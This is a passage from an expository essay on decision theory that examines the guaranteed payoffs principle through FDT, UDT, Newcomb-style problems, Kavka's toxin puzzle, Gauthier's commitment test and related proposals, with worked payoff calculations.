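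This depends on a detail that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unclear. Their formula for this case includes the observation that B is full, but their arithmetic gives weight to the possibility that B is empty. If the agent set her output and then discarded every case in which B is empty, taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000 and taking B alone $1,000,000, so she would take both and FDT would satisfy the principle here. To reach their verdict, she must still count the possibility that B is empty after seeing that it is full.

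"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" accepts the consequences of rejecting the principle most openly in a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information and cost each of them $1,000,000 unless the agent sends $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

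When the letter arrives, the agent knows that paying will cost her $1,000 and refusing will cost her $1,000,000. Under the principle she should pay, and CDT and EDT agents do. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. An FDT agent calculates that if her output is "pay", she is always blackmailed and loses $1,000. If her output is "refuse", she is blackmailed nine times in 10,000 and loses an average of $900. She therefore refuses, even when she has the letter in her hand and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the probability of a mistake were above one in 1,000, she would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she picks the act with the better hypothetical even if that means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations".

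Schwarz points out that when the blackmailer is infallible, the agent in this calculation evaluates refusal by considering only scenarios in which no threat arrives and she therefore refuses nothing. These can't be scenarios of what would happen if she refused, because "if she were to refuse, she would refuse" is trivially true in ordinary English. Schwarz recommends that defenders of FDT instead say that the agent supposes that FDT returns "refuse" in this problem. This wording makes the conflict with the principle easier to see, because the principle ranks acts by what they would yield in the actual state, whereas FDT ranks outputs by what else would be true if the function returned them.

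### A bet on a coin

A commenter on MacAskill's post devised a simpler case that conflicts with the principle, in which nothing the agent does could have changed what she sees. A good predictor offers her a bet on a fair coin. If she calls the toss wrongly, she owes $1 but can refuse to pay. If she calls it correctly, the predictor pays her $2, but only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. The bet has no effect on the rest of her life.

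Assume that the predictor is always right. If the agent's policy is to pay when she loses, she wins $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time:

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

If the predictor is always right, a policy of backing out is worth $0, because she never loses anything and he never pays her. Judged by the prior probabilities, a policy of paying is worth 50 cents more for every dollar staked. If he is right 99% of the time, paying is worth 49 cents per dollar and backing out is worth 1 cent. Paying is the better policy as long as he is right more than 75% of the time.

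She calls heads, and the coin lands tails. She is now certain of the state. Paying costs her $1 and backing out costs nothing, so under the guaranteed payoffs principle she should back out. CDT and EDT agents back out. A UDT agent pays, because she chose her policy by the value it had before the toss. The commenter complained that the principle prevents an agent from cooperating with herself across different ways the world might have gone. He also admitted that the step from considering only what one's act brings about to considering everything needs a better justification than it has received.

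The coin bet separates two features of FDT that appear together in the transparent Newcomb problem. The agent's output affects whether the box is full in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't affect how the coin landed in the bet, so supposing a different output there cannot change what she has observed. An FDT agent pays because, under Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, she doesn't discard the possibility of heads when she sees tails.

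An agent might update on what she sees and only then suppose different outputs. In the transparent problem, she expected to take B alone, so when she finds B full, she concludes that the predictor was right about her. When she then supposes that her output is "both", she imagines that the predictor foresaw this too and left B empty, so she leaves the $1,000. In the coin bet, she backs out because she no longer gives any weight to the possibility that she won the toss.

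| | Transparent Newcomb problem, B full | Coin bet, after losing |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the principle | both | back out |
| CDT and EDT | both | back out |
| Update first, then suppose a different output | B alone | back out |
| FDT as published, and UDT | B alone | pay |

Adding an ordinary update to FDT would therefore remove the conflict in the coin bet but not in the transparent Newcomb problem. To satisfy the principle in both cases, the agent would have to keep her observations fixed when she supposes a different output.

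### Where they agree with the principle

Neither theory gives strange advice when nothing depends on a prediction. Suppose an agent will observe which state K obtains and then perform f(K), the act her policy f assigns to it. If her policy makes no difference to which state obtains, and her payoff in a state depends only on what she does there, then

EU(f) = Σ P(K) · u(f(K), K), summed over all states K.

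Each term contains the act for only one state, so the agent can maximise the sum by choosing the best act for each state separately, as the guaranteed payoffs principle requires. For example, a UDT agent who looks into two envelopes and finds $20 and $50 takes the $50.

The conflicts arise when one of the two assumptions fails. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the probability that B is full depends on what the agent would do on seeing it full. In the coin bet, the probabilities stay at one half, but the payoff for winning depends on what she would do if she lost.

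UDT also has a small gap like the one in EDT. If the prior gives a state probability 0, the act chosen in that state doesn't affect the policy's value, so UDT permits both the act that the principle requires and worse ones. For example, an agent who gave no credence to finding $50 in an envelope could find it there and take the $20 instead without violating UDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that FDT agrees with CDT and EDT whenever the agent's act causes everything correlated with it except the decision function that produced the act. They regard these settings as simple, and most of a person's daily choices are of this kind.

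*Towards a New Decision Theory* gives an example of how an agent who never updates can still learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red. A scoring rule rewards it for giving high probabilities to what happens. The agent's prior covers every order in which the balls could be drawn, so it can look for the policy with the best average score. That policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent who updated in the usual way would state the same probabilities.

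MacAskill added another objection after a reader of his draft suggested judging FDT by expected utility under the prior. In his example, a woman initially thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He argued that the avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility under her prior, but that she should obviously choose hummus. As he had understood FDT from the paper, it recommends avocado.

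The commenter replied that MacAskill had compared acts when he should have compared policies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose her prior credence that she will prefer avocado is 0.7, and a sandwich is worth 10 if it is the kind she prefers and 6 if it isn't. Always choosing avocado is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, always choosing hummus is worth 7.2, and choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 10. The last policy is worth the most, and under it she eats hummus if she has tasted both and prefers hummus.

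The reply also works for FDT. In the published formula, the agent sets her output for the observations she has made. Changing what she would do if she found she liked hummus doesn't affect what happens if she finds she likes avocado. MacAskill's objection would succeed against a theory that used the prior to choose one act and kept to it whatever happened, but neither UDT nor FDT does that. The objection's failure doesn't show that the prior is the right standard.

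### Certainty from the beginning

The same commenter suggested that a defender of FDT could accept the guaranteed payoffs principle in a different form. MacAskill's version applies once an agent has become certain of the state. In the alternative, she must be certain from the beginning, by the prior that defines the problem:

If an agent is already certain of the state and of each act's outcome before she observes anything, she should choose the act with the highest utility.

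A gambler who bets at excellent odds and loses has not made a mistake, even though she now knows the bet cost her money. The commenter thinks objecting to FDT because of what an agent knows after an unlucky prediction is like calling her bet a mistake. In the coin bet, the agent wasn't certain at the start how the coin would land, so the alternative principle doesn't forbid her to pay.

FDT still violates this version of the principle as stated. Suppose the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem is infallible, and an FDT agent has worked out in advance that she will leave the $1,000. She is then certain from the start that B will be full. With B full, taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000, so under this version she should take both. She doesn't, because when she supposes that her output is "both", B is empty.

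The principle fits FDT and UDT only if it requires the agent to be certain of the state *on the supposition of each policy*. If K has probability 1 under every policy, the value of a policy is what it yields in K, and both theories recommend the policy that yields the most. CDT and EDT agents can also accept this version of the principle.

But it covers far fewer cases than MacAskill's. It doesn't apply to the woman with the open envelopes, for example, because she didn't know what they held until she looked. Under UDT and FDT, she should still take the $50, but only because nobody has predicted her choice.

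Under the new principle, an agent's choice can also depend on where the decision problem begins. Suppose that a problem starts with $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B, both in plain view, and includes no earlier stage at which B might have been left empty. The prior for this problem assigns certainty to B being full, so a UDT agent takes both boxes. If the problem starts earlier, with a predictor deciding whether to fill B, she takes only B. A CDT or EDT agent would treat these as the same choice because the boxes and payoffs in front of her are the same. In Dai's account the starting point is definite, because a programmer writes the prior into the machine. It is harder to say which of a person's past credences should count as her prior.

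*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* offers a different defence, which keeps MacAskill's principle and denies that FDT violates it. It argues that an agent whose predictor simulates her can't know whether she is the real person or the simulation, so she can't be certain of her act's outcome. The post compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. The post argues that asking what she should do "if the coin came up tails" is pointless because she can't tell that it did.

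This defence covers only predictors who run simulations. If the predictor analysed the agent's brain instead, as a reader of the post suggested, FDT would still give the same advice, which would conflict with the principle.

### Verdicts that rest on stipulated dependence

All of these FDT verdicts assume that the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares put this dependence into the graph G by hand. There is no agreed method for inferring such a graph from evidence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

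The difficulty is that a decision function's output is a mathematical fact. If the function actually returns "B alone" for a full box, then supposing that it returns "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz notes that mathematicians reason from false suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that approach, if the function returned "both", B would be empty and would also contain a million. He adds that the agent's credences under the supposition may not obey the rules of probability, because she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false.

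He also asks whether the function's outputs for other inputs stay fixed when the agent supposes a different output for one input. The calculation for the transparent Newcomb problem assumed that they do, since the agent changed her response to a full box and kept her response to an empty one. This assumption affects the totals by at most $990, which is too little to change her choice. It could matter more in a problem where the responses had similar stakes.

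*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* extends the argument to predictors who don't model the agent. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor only checks where the agent is from. MacAskill thinks that on the most natural interpretation, FDT treats this as a mere statistical correlation. With transparent boxes, G would then contain no link from the agent's output to the prediction. Box B would be just as likely to be full whichever output she supposes, and "both" would be worth $1,000 more whenever it is full. She would therefore take both boxes, so FDT would satisfy the guaranteed payoffs principle here.

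The commenter on his draft replied that there might be some dependence even here. If a tenth of Scots had read the same fairy tale as children, and it had shaped how they decide, then an agent who had also read it might have to suppose that these other readers chose differently whenever she supposed that her own output was different. He thought that such a weak link might not be enough to change the prediction. But with these payoffs, even a very small change in probability can affect what she should do. Suppose B has a 50% chance of being full if the agent's output is "both". She should leave the $1,000 if the chance rises to 50.1% when her output is "B alone", and take it if the chance stays at 50%. Whether FDT violates the principle can therefore depend on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

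UDT has a similar gap. Dai's program relies on what he calls a "mathematical intuition" to estimate what would happen if it returned a given output, and McAllister notes that Dai doesn't explain precisely how this works. The gap is harmless if the predictor is completely specified. For example, if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program on the same data, the copy must return whatever the agent returns. MacAskill disputes even this for FDT, because he doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different things if it means "negative".

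If he is right about this, FDT gives no definite advice in the transparent Newcomb problem, so it is unclear whether FDT violates his principle there. Yudkowsky and Soares don't use this defense, because they stipulate that the prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

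## Plans and commitments that conflict with it

Conflicts with the guaranteed payoffs principle are older than FDT and do not require a predictor. An agent may benefit from planning to do something, but when the time comes to do it, she already has the benefit, and carrying out the plan would only make her worse off. By then she is certain what each act would bring, so under the principle she should drop the plan. But if she can foresee this, she may be unable to make the plan at all.

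### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes the best-known case. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, and after that she is free to change her mind.

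Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. Her payoffs in the afternoon are then these:

| | The money has arrived | The money has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| She doesn't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

She has checked her account, so she is certain whether she has been paid. Under the guaranteed payoffs principle, she should not drink from the vial. But if she realises this at midnight and expects to act accordingly, she does not intend to drink, and the billionaire pays her nothing. A woman who would drink gets the million and is ill for a day.

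Kavka's contract forbids the agent to arrange that, if she doesn't drink, a hitman will kill her or her assets will go to the political party she likes least. It also forbids her to have a hypnotist implant the intention. Hiring a hitman would remove the conflict with the principle, because drinking would then be her best act in the afternoon. Kavka also rules out statistical evidence that people who drink are more likely to get the money. Either nobody has received the offer before, or past winners drank less often than past losers.

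He concludes that people can't form intentions at will. On his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself. The million dollars gives the woman a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink, so she can't form the intention, much as she couldn't believe something for money without evidence. He had made similar points in 1978 about deterrence, where the intention is conditional, as when a country intends to retaliate if attacked.

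The scanner detects her state of mind, whereas Newcomb's predictor forecasts an act. The intention causes the payment, so even a CDT agent has reason to want to have it. In Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver rescues a man from the desert only if the driver can tell that the man will pay him in town. Once they reach town, the man faces the same choice as she does.

### Separability

Suppose somebody gives a woman $1,000,000 as a present and later puts a vial of toxin in front of her, with no reward for drinking it. Nobody thinks she should drink. She has the same remaining options as the woman in Kavka's story has once the money has arrived. According to *separability*, the two women should therefore make the same choice.

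Separability is a condition on choices in *decision trees*, diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. It requires an agent at any point to choose as she should if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole problem. Her earlier plans and the branches not taken make no difference to what she should choose unless they affect what can still happen.

The guaranteed payoffs principle follows for a last choice with no chance left:

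1. At such a point, the continuation consists only of acts, each leading to an outcome that the agent knows.
2. If that were the whole problem, with no history and no predictor, she should choose the act with the best outcome.
3. By separability, she should choose the same act in the original tree.

A UDT agent accepts step 2, because in a fresh problem her policy affects only what she does next. She rejects step 3, as does anyone who thinks the woman in Kavka's toxin puzzle should drink the toxin.

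Separability is the stronger condition because it also applies to choices made while chance events are still to come. A person who let past plans influence her choices while any uncertainty remained, but ignored them once it was gone, could obey the principle while violating separability.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended giving up separability in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished three kinds of agent. A *myopic* agent adopts the plan that looks best now and abandons it if something else looks better later. A *sophisticated* agent adopts only plans she expects to carry out. A *resolute* agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and adjusts her later choices to fit it. As long as events turn out as she expected, she keeps to the plan even where she would choose differently if she had made no plan. If she is offered Kavka's deal, she plans to drink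 the toxin and then drinks it.

One of his arguments is that a sophisticated person may pay to bind herself when a resolute person need not. Suppose the billionaire lifts his ban on outside help, and an entrepreneur offers to make sure that the woman drinks, for a fee of $5,000. If she is sophisticated, she should accept, and she ends up with the equivalent of $985,000. If she is resolute, she does the same things without the entrepreneur and keeps the fee, so she is $5,000 better off however events turn out.

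Defenders of separability reply that she could *not* have done it herself, because people can make resolutions but always choose afresh when the moment arrives. This is doubtful as psychology, since people sometimes keep resolutions they have come to regret. Bermúdez (2010) raises a better objection, which is that resolute choice appeals to someone assessing a whole course of action from outside or in advance, but loses its appeal at the moment when she has to act. At midnight the woman can see why it would be good to be resolute. In the afternoon she would need a reason to pick up the vial, but the money is in the bank and everything that made the plan attractive has already happened.

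### Gauthier's test for keeping a plan

David Gauthier tried to supply such a reason. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each does better if they harvest together, but the neighbour will help only if she expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, he doesn't care about her, and she is too good a judge of sincerity for him to fool her. In figures borrowed from one of Gauthier's later examples, the outcome is worth 10 to the farmer if she helps him and he doesn't repay her, 8 if they help each other, and 5 if he harvests alone.

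Once the farmer's own crops are in, he can get 10 by breaking his promise to help or 8 by keeping it. Under the guaranteed payoffs principle, he should break it. But if he accepts this, he can't sincerely promise to help, and he is left with 5.

Gauthier's solution applies to agents who have done something they could not have done while intending to act otherwise later, such as sincerely giving their word. Such an agent should compare how her life will go if she keeps to the plan with how she would have expected it to go had she made no commitment. She should keep to the plan if doing so is at least as good. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best now. So the farmer compares 8 with 5 and helps his neighbour, and Kavka's woman compares $990,000 with nothing and drinks the toxin.

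The comparison is with making no commitment, not with the best commitment the agent could have made. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. The buyer was careless, but if the object is worth $100 to him, he should still pay. Otherwise, nobody who knew how he reasoned could rely on his offers. By contrast, suppose a man promises to meet a friend for no important reason, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for a vital interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so he may stay at home.

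Gauthier answers people who think it mad to drink the toxin by describing another way to earn the million. Suppose the woman could let someone tie her to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning, and the billionaire would accept this as an intention to drink. Most people would agree that a million dollars is worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Simply deciding to drink would spare her the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. But on the couch she has no choice to make in the morning, so a defender of the guaranteed payoffs principle can recommend the couch and still say that a woman who is free to leave the vial alone should do so.

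Gauthier once held a simpler view, that an agent should carry out any plan that was rational to adopt, provided she still agrees that it was rational given what she knew then. He abandoned this view because of threats. For example, a farmer might threaten to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops contributing. If the threat fails, the farmer knows that making it did him no good, and if he carries it out, he loses the use of the lane and gains nothing. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises it, Gauthier came to accept that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects that doing so will leave one worse off than never having formed it.

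The new test divides cases that UDT treats alike. Suppose the agent in each of the earlier cases adopted her plan in advance and the predictor responded to it. The verdicts are then these:

| | Guaranteed payoffs principle | Gauthier's 1994 test | Keep the plan that was best at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, money received | don't drink | drink | drink |
| Transparent Newcomb problem, B full | take both | take B alone | take B alone |
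| Coin bet, after losing | back out | back out | pay |
| Mechanical Blackmail, letter received | pay | pay | refuse |
| Bomb, bomb visible | Right | Right | Left |

Under Gauthier's test, an agent breaks the guaranteed payoffs principle only when her plan has worked. When it has failed, as in the last three rows, she is worse off than if she had not made it, and she does what the principle requires.

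This can leave both people worse off when luck is involved. Suppose there is a 20% chance that returning the neighbour's help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8, and he learns which only after giving his word. Promising has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than the 5 he gets without her help. But under the test, he will break the promise if he is unlucky. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. Her expected value from helping is only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so she doesn't help. He gets 5 and she gets 9, whereas they could expect 6.4 and 10 if he would keep his promise even when unlucky.

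Gauthier's remedy lets an agent judge a whole policy, so that she can keep an unlucky promise if keeping such promises has left her better off overall. A person who regularly makes bets like the one on the coin could pay her losses for this reason. The remedy doesn't cover what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would ruin her if it failed, because nothing else the policy had brought her could make up for it. For the same reason, she would not take the bomb. He admits that some useful commitments are therefore unavailable to a rational agent. On his view, no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them looks best from every point in a person's life.

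### Games with one player

In a reply posted under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski defends UDT by comparing decision problems to single-player games, in which a *strategy* corresponds to a policy in UDT. The best strategy overall has the highest expected payoff from the start of the game tree, and Demski holds that UDT is optimal in this sense. One can also require *subgame-optimality*, which means that the strategy must be best from every point in the tree as well. Demski thinks CDT's advice in Bomb results from this extra requirement.

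In most one-player games, the requirement adds little. A strategy can't be best overall if it includes a bad choice at a point the player might reach, since she could do better by changing only that choice. A best overall strategy can include bad choices only at points she has no chance of reaching.

If the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem simulates the agent, her choice on seeing box B full occurs twice in the decision tree, once in the simulation and once in reality. She can't tell these points apart, so her strategy assigns them the same act. Evaluated from the start of the tree, the best strategy is to take only box B. Yet at the real choice, with $1 million already in box B, taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

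The comparison clarifies what UDT agents maximise, but it settles less than it seems to. Game theorists don't normally let a subgame begin at a point that the player can't distinguish from a point outside it, so "subgame-optimal" describes CDT's advice only loosely here. Someone who accepts separability will also ask why we should judge a choice made near the end of the tree from the tree's start. Demski answers that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they fare in that whole process. But anyone who accepts separability rejects that way of judging them.

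### Rational irrationality

A defender of the principle can grant that commitments are valuable but deny that this makes it rational to keep them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used the term "rational irrationality" for cases where it is rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, though the later act is still irrational.

Gauthier considers an objector of this kind, who he says might be Parfit. The objector thinks that the farmer has no good reason to return his neighbour's help, but has excellent reason to convince himself that he does. If the farmer succeeds, he can sincerely promise to help, and he gets 8 instead of 5. He will then help her because of a false belief about what he has reason to do. On this view, the guaranteed payoffs principle still holds as a norm on acts.

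Gauthier's main complaint is that this makes rationality self-defeating. The farmer's reasons come from his aim that his life go well, yet he serves that aim best by no longer being guided by those reasons. The objector can compare this with belief. A sick man may live longer if he overestimates his chances, but the benefit doesn't make his belief true or well supported. Gauthier replies that beliefs can be judged by their truth, which doesn't depend on how people reason, but acts have no such standard. For him, an act is rational if good deliberation supports it, and deliberation is good if using it makes one's life go best.

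He concedes that the objector's position is consistent and claims only that a theory without this self-defeating feature is better. This weakens the complaint, especially since his own theory prevents people from making some valuable commitments. A more practical difficulty is that rational irrationality helps only people who can alter their own minds, and Kavka's contract rules out the known ways of doing so.

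### Global CDT

MacAskill proposes judging acts and dispositions separately. On his general theory, the right act, character, motive or set of rules is in each case the one that maximises expected utility. *Global CDT* is this theory with expected utility calculated causally. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect. But if the agent will face many such dilemmas, or others can tell what sort of person she is, the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. He makes the same point about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

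He rejects the label "rational irrationality" because the act is irrational and only the disposition that leads to it is rational. A rational disposition therefore never makes an irrational act rational, and the guaranteed payoffs principle holds for acts without exception. MacAskill suspects that FDT's defenders blur this distinction. They compare theories by how well their followers do, which is a test of decision procedures, and then treat whatever the best procedure recommends as the right act. Some moral theories are deliberately built this way. Under rule-consequentialism, for example, an act is right if it conforms to the best set of rules, even when another act would have better consequences.

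MacAskill thinks Global CDT can deliver everything people want from FDT. A proposal from July 2026, which calls FDT "commitment theory", disputes this with a variant of the coin bet. The variant replaces the coin with something that could never have turned out differently, such as whether a certain digit of π is even. An agent first considers the bet when she already knows that she has lost. At that point, a disposition to pay would cost her $1 and have no expected benefit, because she is certain whether the digit is even. Global CDT therefore favours both refusing to pay and being disposed to refuse. It matches FDT only for agents who formed the right disposition in time, and nobody can do that for every situation.

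A similar problem arises if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the forecast before the agent was born. No change the agent makes to her character now can affect that forecast, so Global CDT gives her no reason to become a one-boxer. MacAskill could accept both results and keep the guaranteed payoffs principle, but he would then have to give up the claim that his theory captures everything attractive about FDT.

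### Cohesive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) takes the opposite course and lets the value of commitment determine which acts are rational. He starts from an argument by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne about the Satan's Apple case. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9.

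Arntzenius and his colleagues blame Eve's inability to bind herself rather than standard decision theory, since she would bind herself in advance to stop after finitely many pieces if she could. Meacham objects that a problem in which she can bind herself is a different problem. The fact that she would have done better in that problem doesn't justify the advice she receives in her actual situation. The same objection applies to anyone who dismisses the toxin puzzle by pointing out that a woman with access to Gauthier's couch could win the million.

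He therefore constructs a rule that requires an agent to act as she would have bound herself to act. A *comprehensive strategy* S is a policy for every decision problem she might face. Its value is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w), summed over all possibilities w.

Here iu(w) is the utility she initially assigned to w, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S. She finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. Unlike the theories of Gauthier and McClennen, this rule requires no earlier plan and no willpower. She need not have thought about the situation before. The rule closely resembles UDT, which Wei Dai had described online the year before.

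The guaranteed payoffs principle does not hold as a norm on acts. Meacham's formula has an evidential and a causal version, which differ in how the agent supposes that she follows a strategy. Meacham acknowledges that on the evidential version she takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, even when both boxes are transparent. In the toxin puzzle, the causal version also conflicts with the principle if following a strategy of drinking includes intending to drink, because the intention causes the payment.

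Meacham answers the objection that an agent should act on her present credences, not her first ones. If "should" here means "maximises expected utility by her present credences", the objection relies on the theory it is meant to support. The agent also still uses what she has learned, because it determines which act her strategy assigns, as in UDT. Meacham admits that it would be arbitrary to use the credences she happened to start life with, and prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Under his rule she should go, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, even though she doubts that she will stay sober.

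A stronger objection comes from how Meacham justifies the rule. He thinks we have reason to accept cohesive decision theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct verdicts. But if the predictor in Bomb forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, the evidential version of the theory favours Left, which is one of the least intuitive verdicts in decision theory. Meacham doesn't claim that his rule is better overall, only that it avoids some problems that standard theories have.

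### Commitment theory

The July 2026 proposal keeps FDT's recommendations but no longer presents them as a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to ignoring blackmailers who threaten only people they expect to pay. An agent could generalise this by committing now to do, in every situation, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who makes this "great commitment" behaves like an FDT agent from then on. Decision theory remains the study of which choices are rational, while commitment theory is the study of what the great commitment covers, and so of when people should get their future selves to choose irrationally.

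On this division, the guaranteed payoffs principle remains true of rational acts, but it no longer determines what the agent will do. In Bomb, she can agree with MacAskill that Right is the rational choice and still take Left out of loyalty to her past self. Unlike Global CDT, the proposal also covers the bet on π, because the commitment extends to situations she never foresaw and she asks which commitment would have been good before she knew the digit.

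The drawback is that the agent now has two conflicting norms and needs to know which to follow. If the norm of rational choice takes priority, she should break the commitment whenever keeping it means taking a known loss. Kavka's difficulty then returns, because she can't sincerely commit herself to something she expects to have no reason to do. If the commitment takes priority, it is hard to see in what sense the other act was the rational one. The proposal's answer is mainly psychological, namely that people who tell themselves in the evening to get up early often do so, even if they don't feel like it in the morning. But someone who gets up early usually still has something to gain by it. The proposal leaves open whether anyone could keep such a commitment when faced with a live bomb.

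## Arguments for and against the principle

MacAskill supports the guaranteed payoffs principle only by remarking that an agent who has no uncertainty doesn't need expected utility theory to work out what to do, though this remark can be expanded into an argument. Other critics of functional decision theory (FDT) argue instead from what an agent gains by breaking the principle.

### The argument from full information

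1. Expected utility is a guide for agents who don't know what their acts would yield.
2. An agent who is certain of the state, and of each act's utility in it, knows what her acts would yield.
3. So she doesn't need expected utility as a guide.
4. She should therefore choose the act with the highest utility.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, provided the agent isn't also certain what she will choose, since she would then have nothing to decide. Premise 1 fits the case of the woman with a sealed envelope. She averages the two possible payoffs, $50 and nothing, because she can't see inside. If she could look, she would have no reason to average them.

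Defenders of UDT reject premise 1. They judge a policy by its expected utility under the prior, and hold that it doesn't become worse when the agent learns how things have turned out. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski defends taking Left in Bomb as optimal under "the very probability distribution used to define the decision problem".

There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. Even if the agent can do without expected utility, it doesn't follow that she should go by utility in the actual state instead. Spencer and Wells propose to fill the gap by distinguishing two senses of "ought". An agent *objectively* ought to take the act with the highest actual value, whether or not she knows which act that is. What she *rationally* ought to do can differ from this only when facts about actual value can't guide her. In their example with three closed boxes,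 she objectively ought to take the box with $10 but rationally ought to take the one with $9. If she knows what is in each box, those facts can guide her, so she rationally ought to take the $10.

Their view also helps a defender of the principle when the agent isn't certain. In the version of Bomb where the agent's eyes and the note mislead her one time in a billion, an EDT agent takes Left. But by ordinary standards she knows that there is a bomb in Left, and she would still know it on the supposition that she takes Right. So facts about actual value can guide her, and she should take Right.

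One-boxers can resist by changing what makes an act objectively right. Spencer and Wells report a suggestion from Arif Ahmed that uses what they call *e-actual value*, the value the agent would expect an act to have if she learned every fact that her choice is no evidence about. In the original Newcomb problem, her choice is evidence about what box B contains, so its contents are not among those facts, and taking B alone has the higher e-actual value. Spencer and Wells find this measure unintuitive. If a Frustrater has put $100 in box A, it seems that the agent objectively ought to take box A, but the $40 envelope has the higher e-actual value.

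When the guaranteed payoffs principle applies, the two measures agree. An agent who is certain that B is full gets no evidence about its contents from her choice, so the million counts on either measure, and taking both boxes scores higher on each. An EDT agent can therefore accept the argument.

A defender of FDT would need another measure, perhaps the value of an act given every fact that doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. When the boxes are transparent, their contents do depend on that function, so the measure excludes them and ranks leaving the $1,000 above taking it. The defender must then tell a bystander who can see both boxes that he is wrong to think the agent would do better to take both. The measure also gives the wrong result for a UDT agent in the coin bet. How the coin landed doesn't depend on her, so the measure includes it, and once she has lost, backing out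 is better by $1. If she pays anyway, she has to deny that learning more such facts always brings her closer to knowing what she ought to do.

### The argument that breaking it brings no benefit

The June 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether a person should set herself on fire for no benefit, and criticises FDT for answering yes. Its argument has this form:

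1. It is irrational to take a known loss unless the act brings a benefit that makes up for it.
2. An agent who breaks the guaranteed payoffs principle takes a known loss, and she knows that her act brings no such benefit.
3. So she acts irrationally.

The essayist adds a case in which everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor simulates a woman to predict whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time and wakes her only if he expects her to do it. Thirty years after waking, she has to decide. Suppose being awake is worth 100 to her and losing her leg subtracts 30. Being disposed to cut is then worth 0.999 × 70 = 69.93, and being disposed not to is worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so an FDT agent cuts off her leg. The essayist finds this crazy, because she is already awake and cutting off her leg can't make that any more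 likely.

Premise 2 is secure because an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so any benefit of cutting would already be part of it. The usual objection is to premise 1. Some defenders of FDT say the agent does benefit, because being disposed to act this way leaves her better off. The essayist answers that when she acts, she knows everything her act will bring about, and none of it is a benefit.

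The reply is stronger in some cases than in others. The woman who cuts off her leg has benefited from her disposition, since she is awake because of it. A woman who is disposed to take Left and finds a bomb there has gained nothing, because her disposition would have saved her $100 only if the predictor had been right. A defense of taking Left therefore has to count benefits she might have had but didn't get. Gauthier's test for keeping a plan distinguishes the two cases on this basis.

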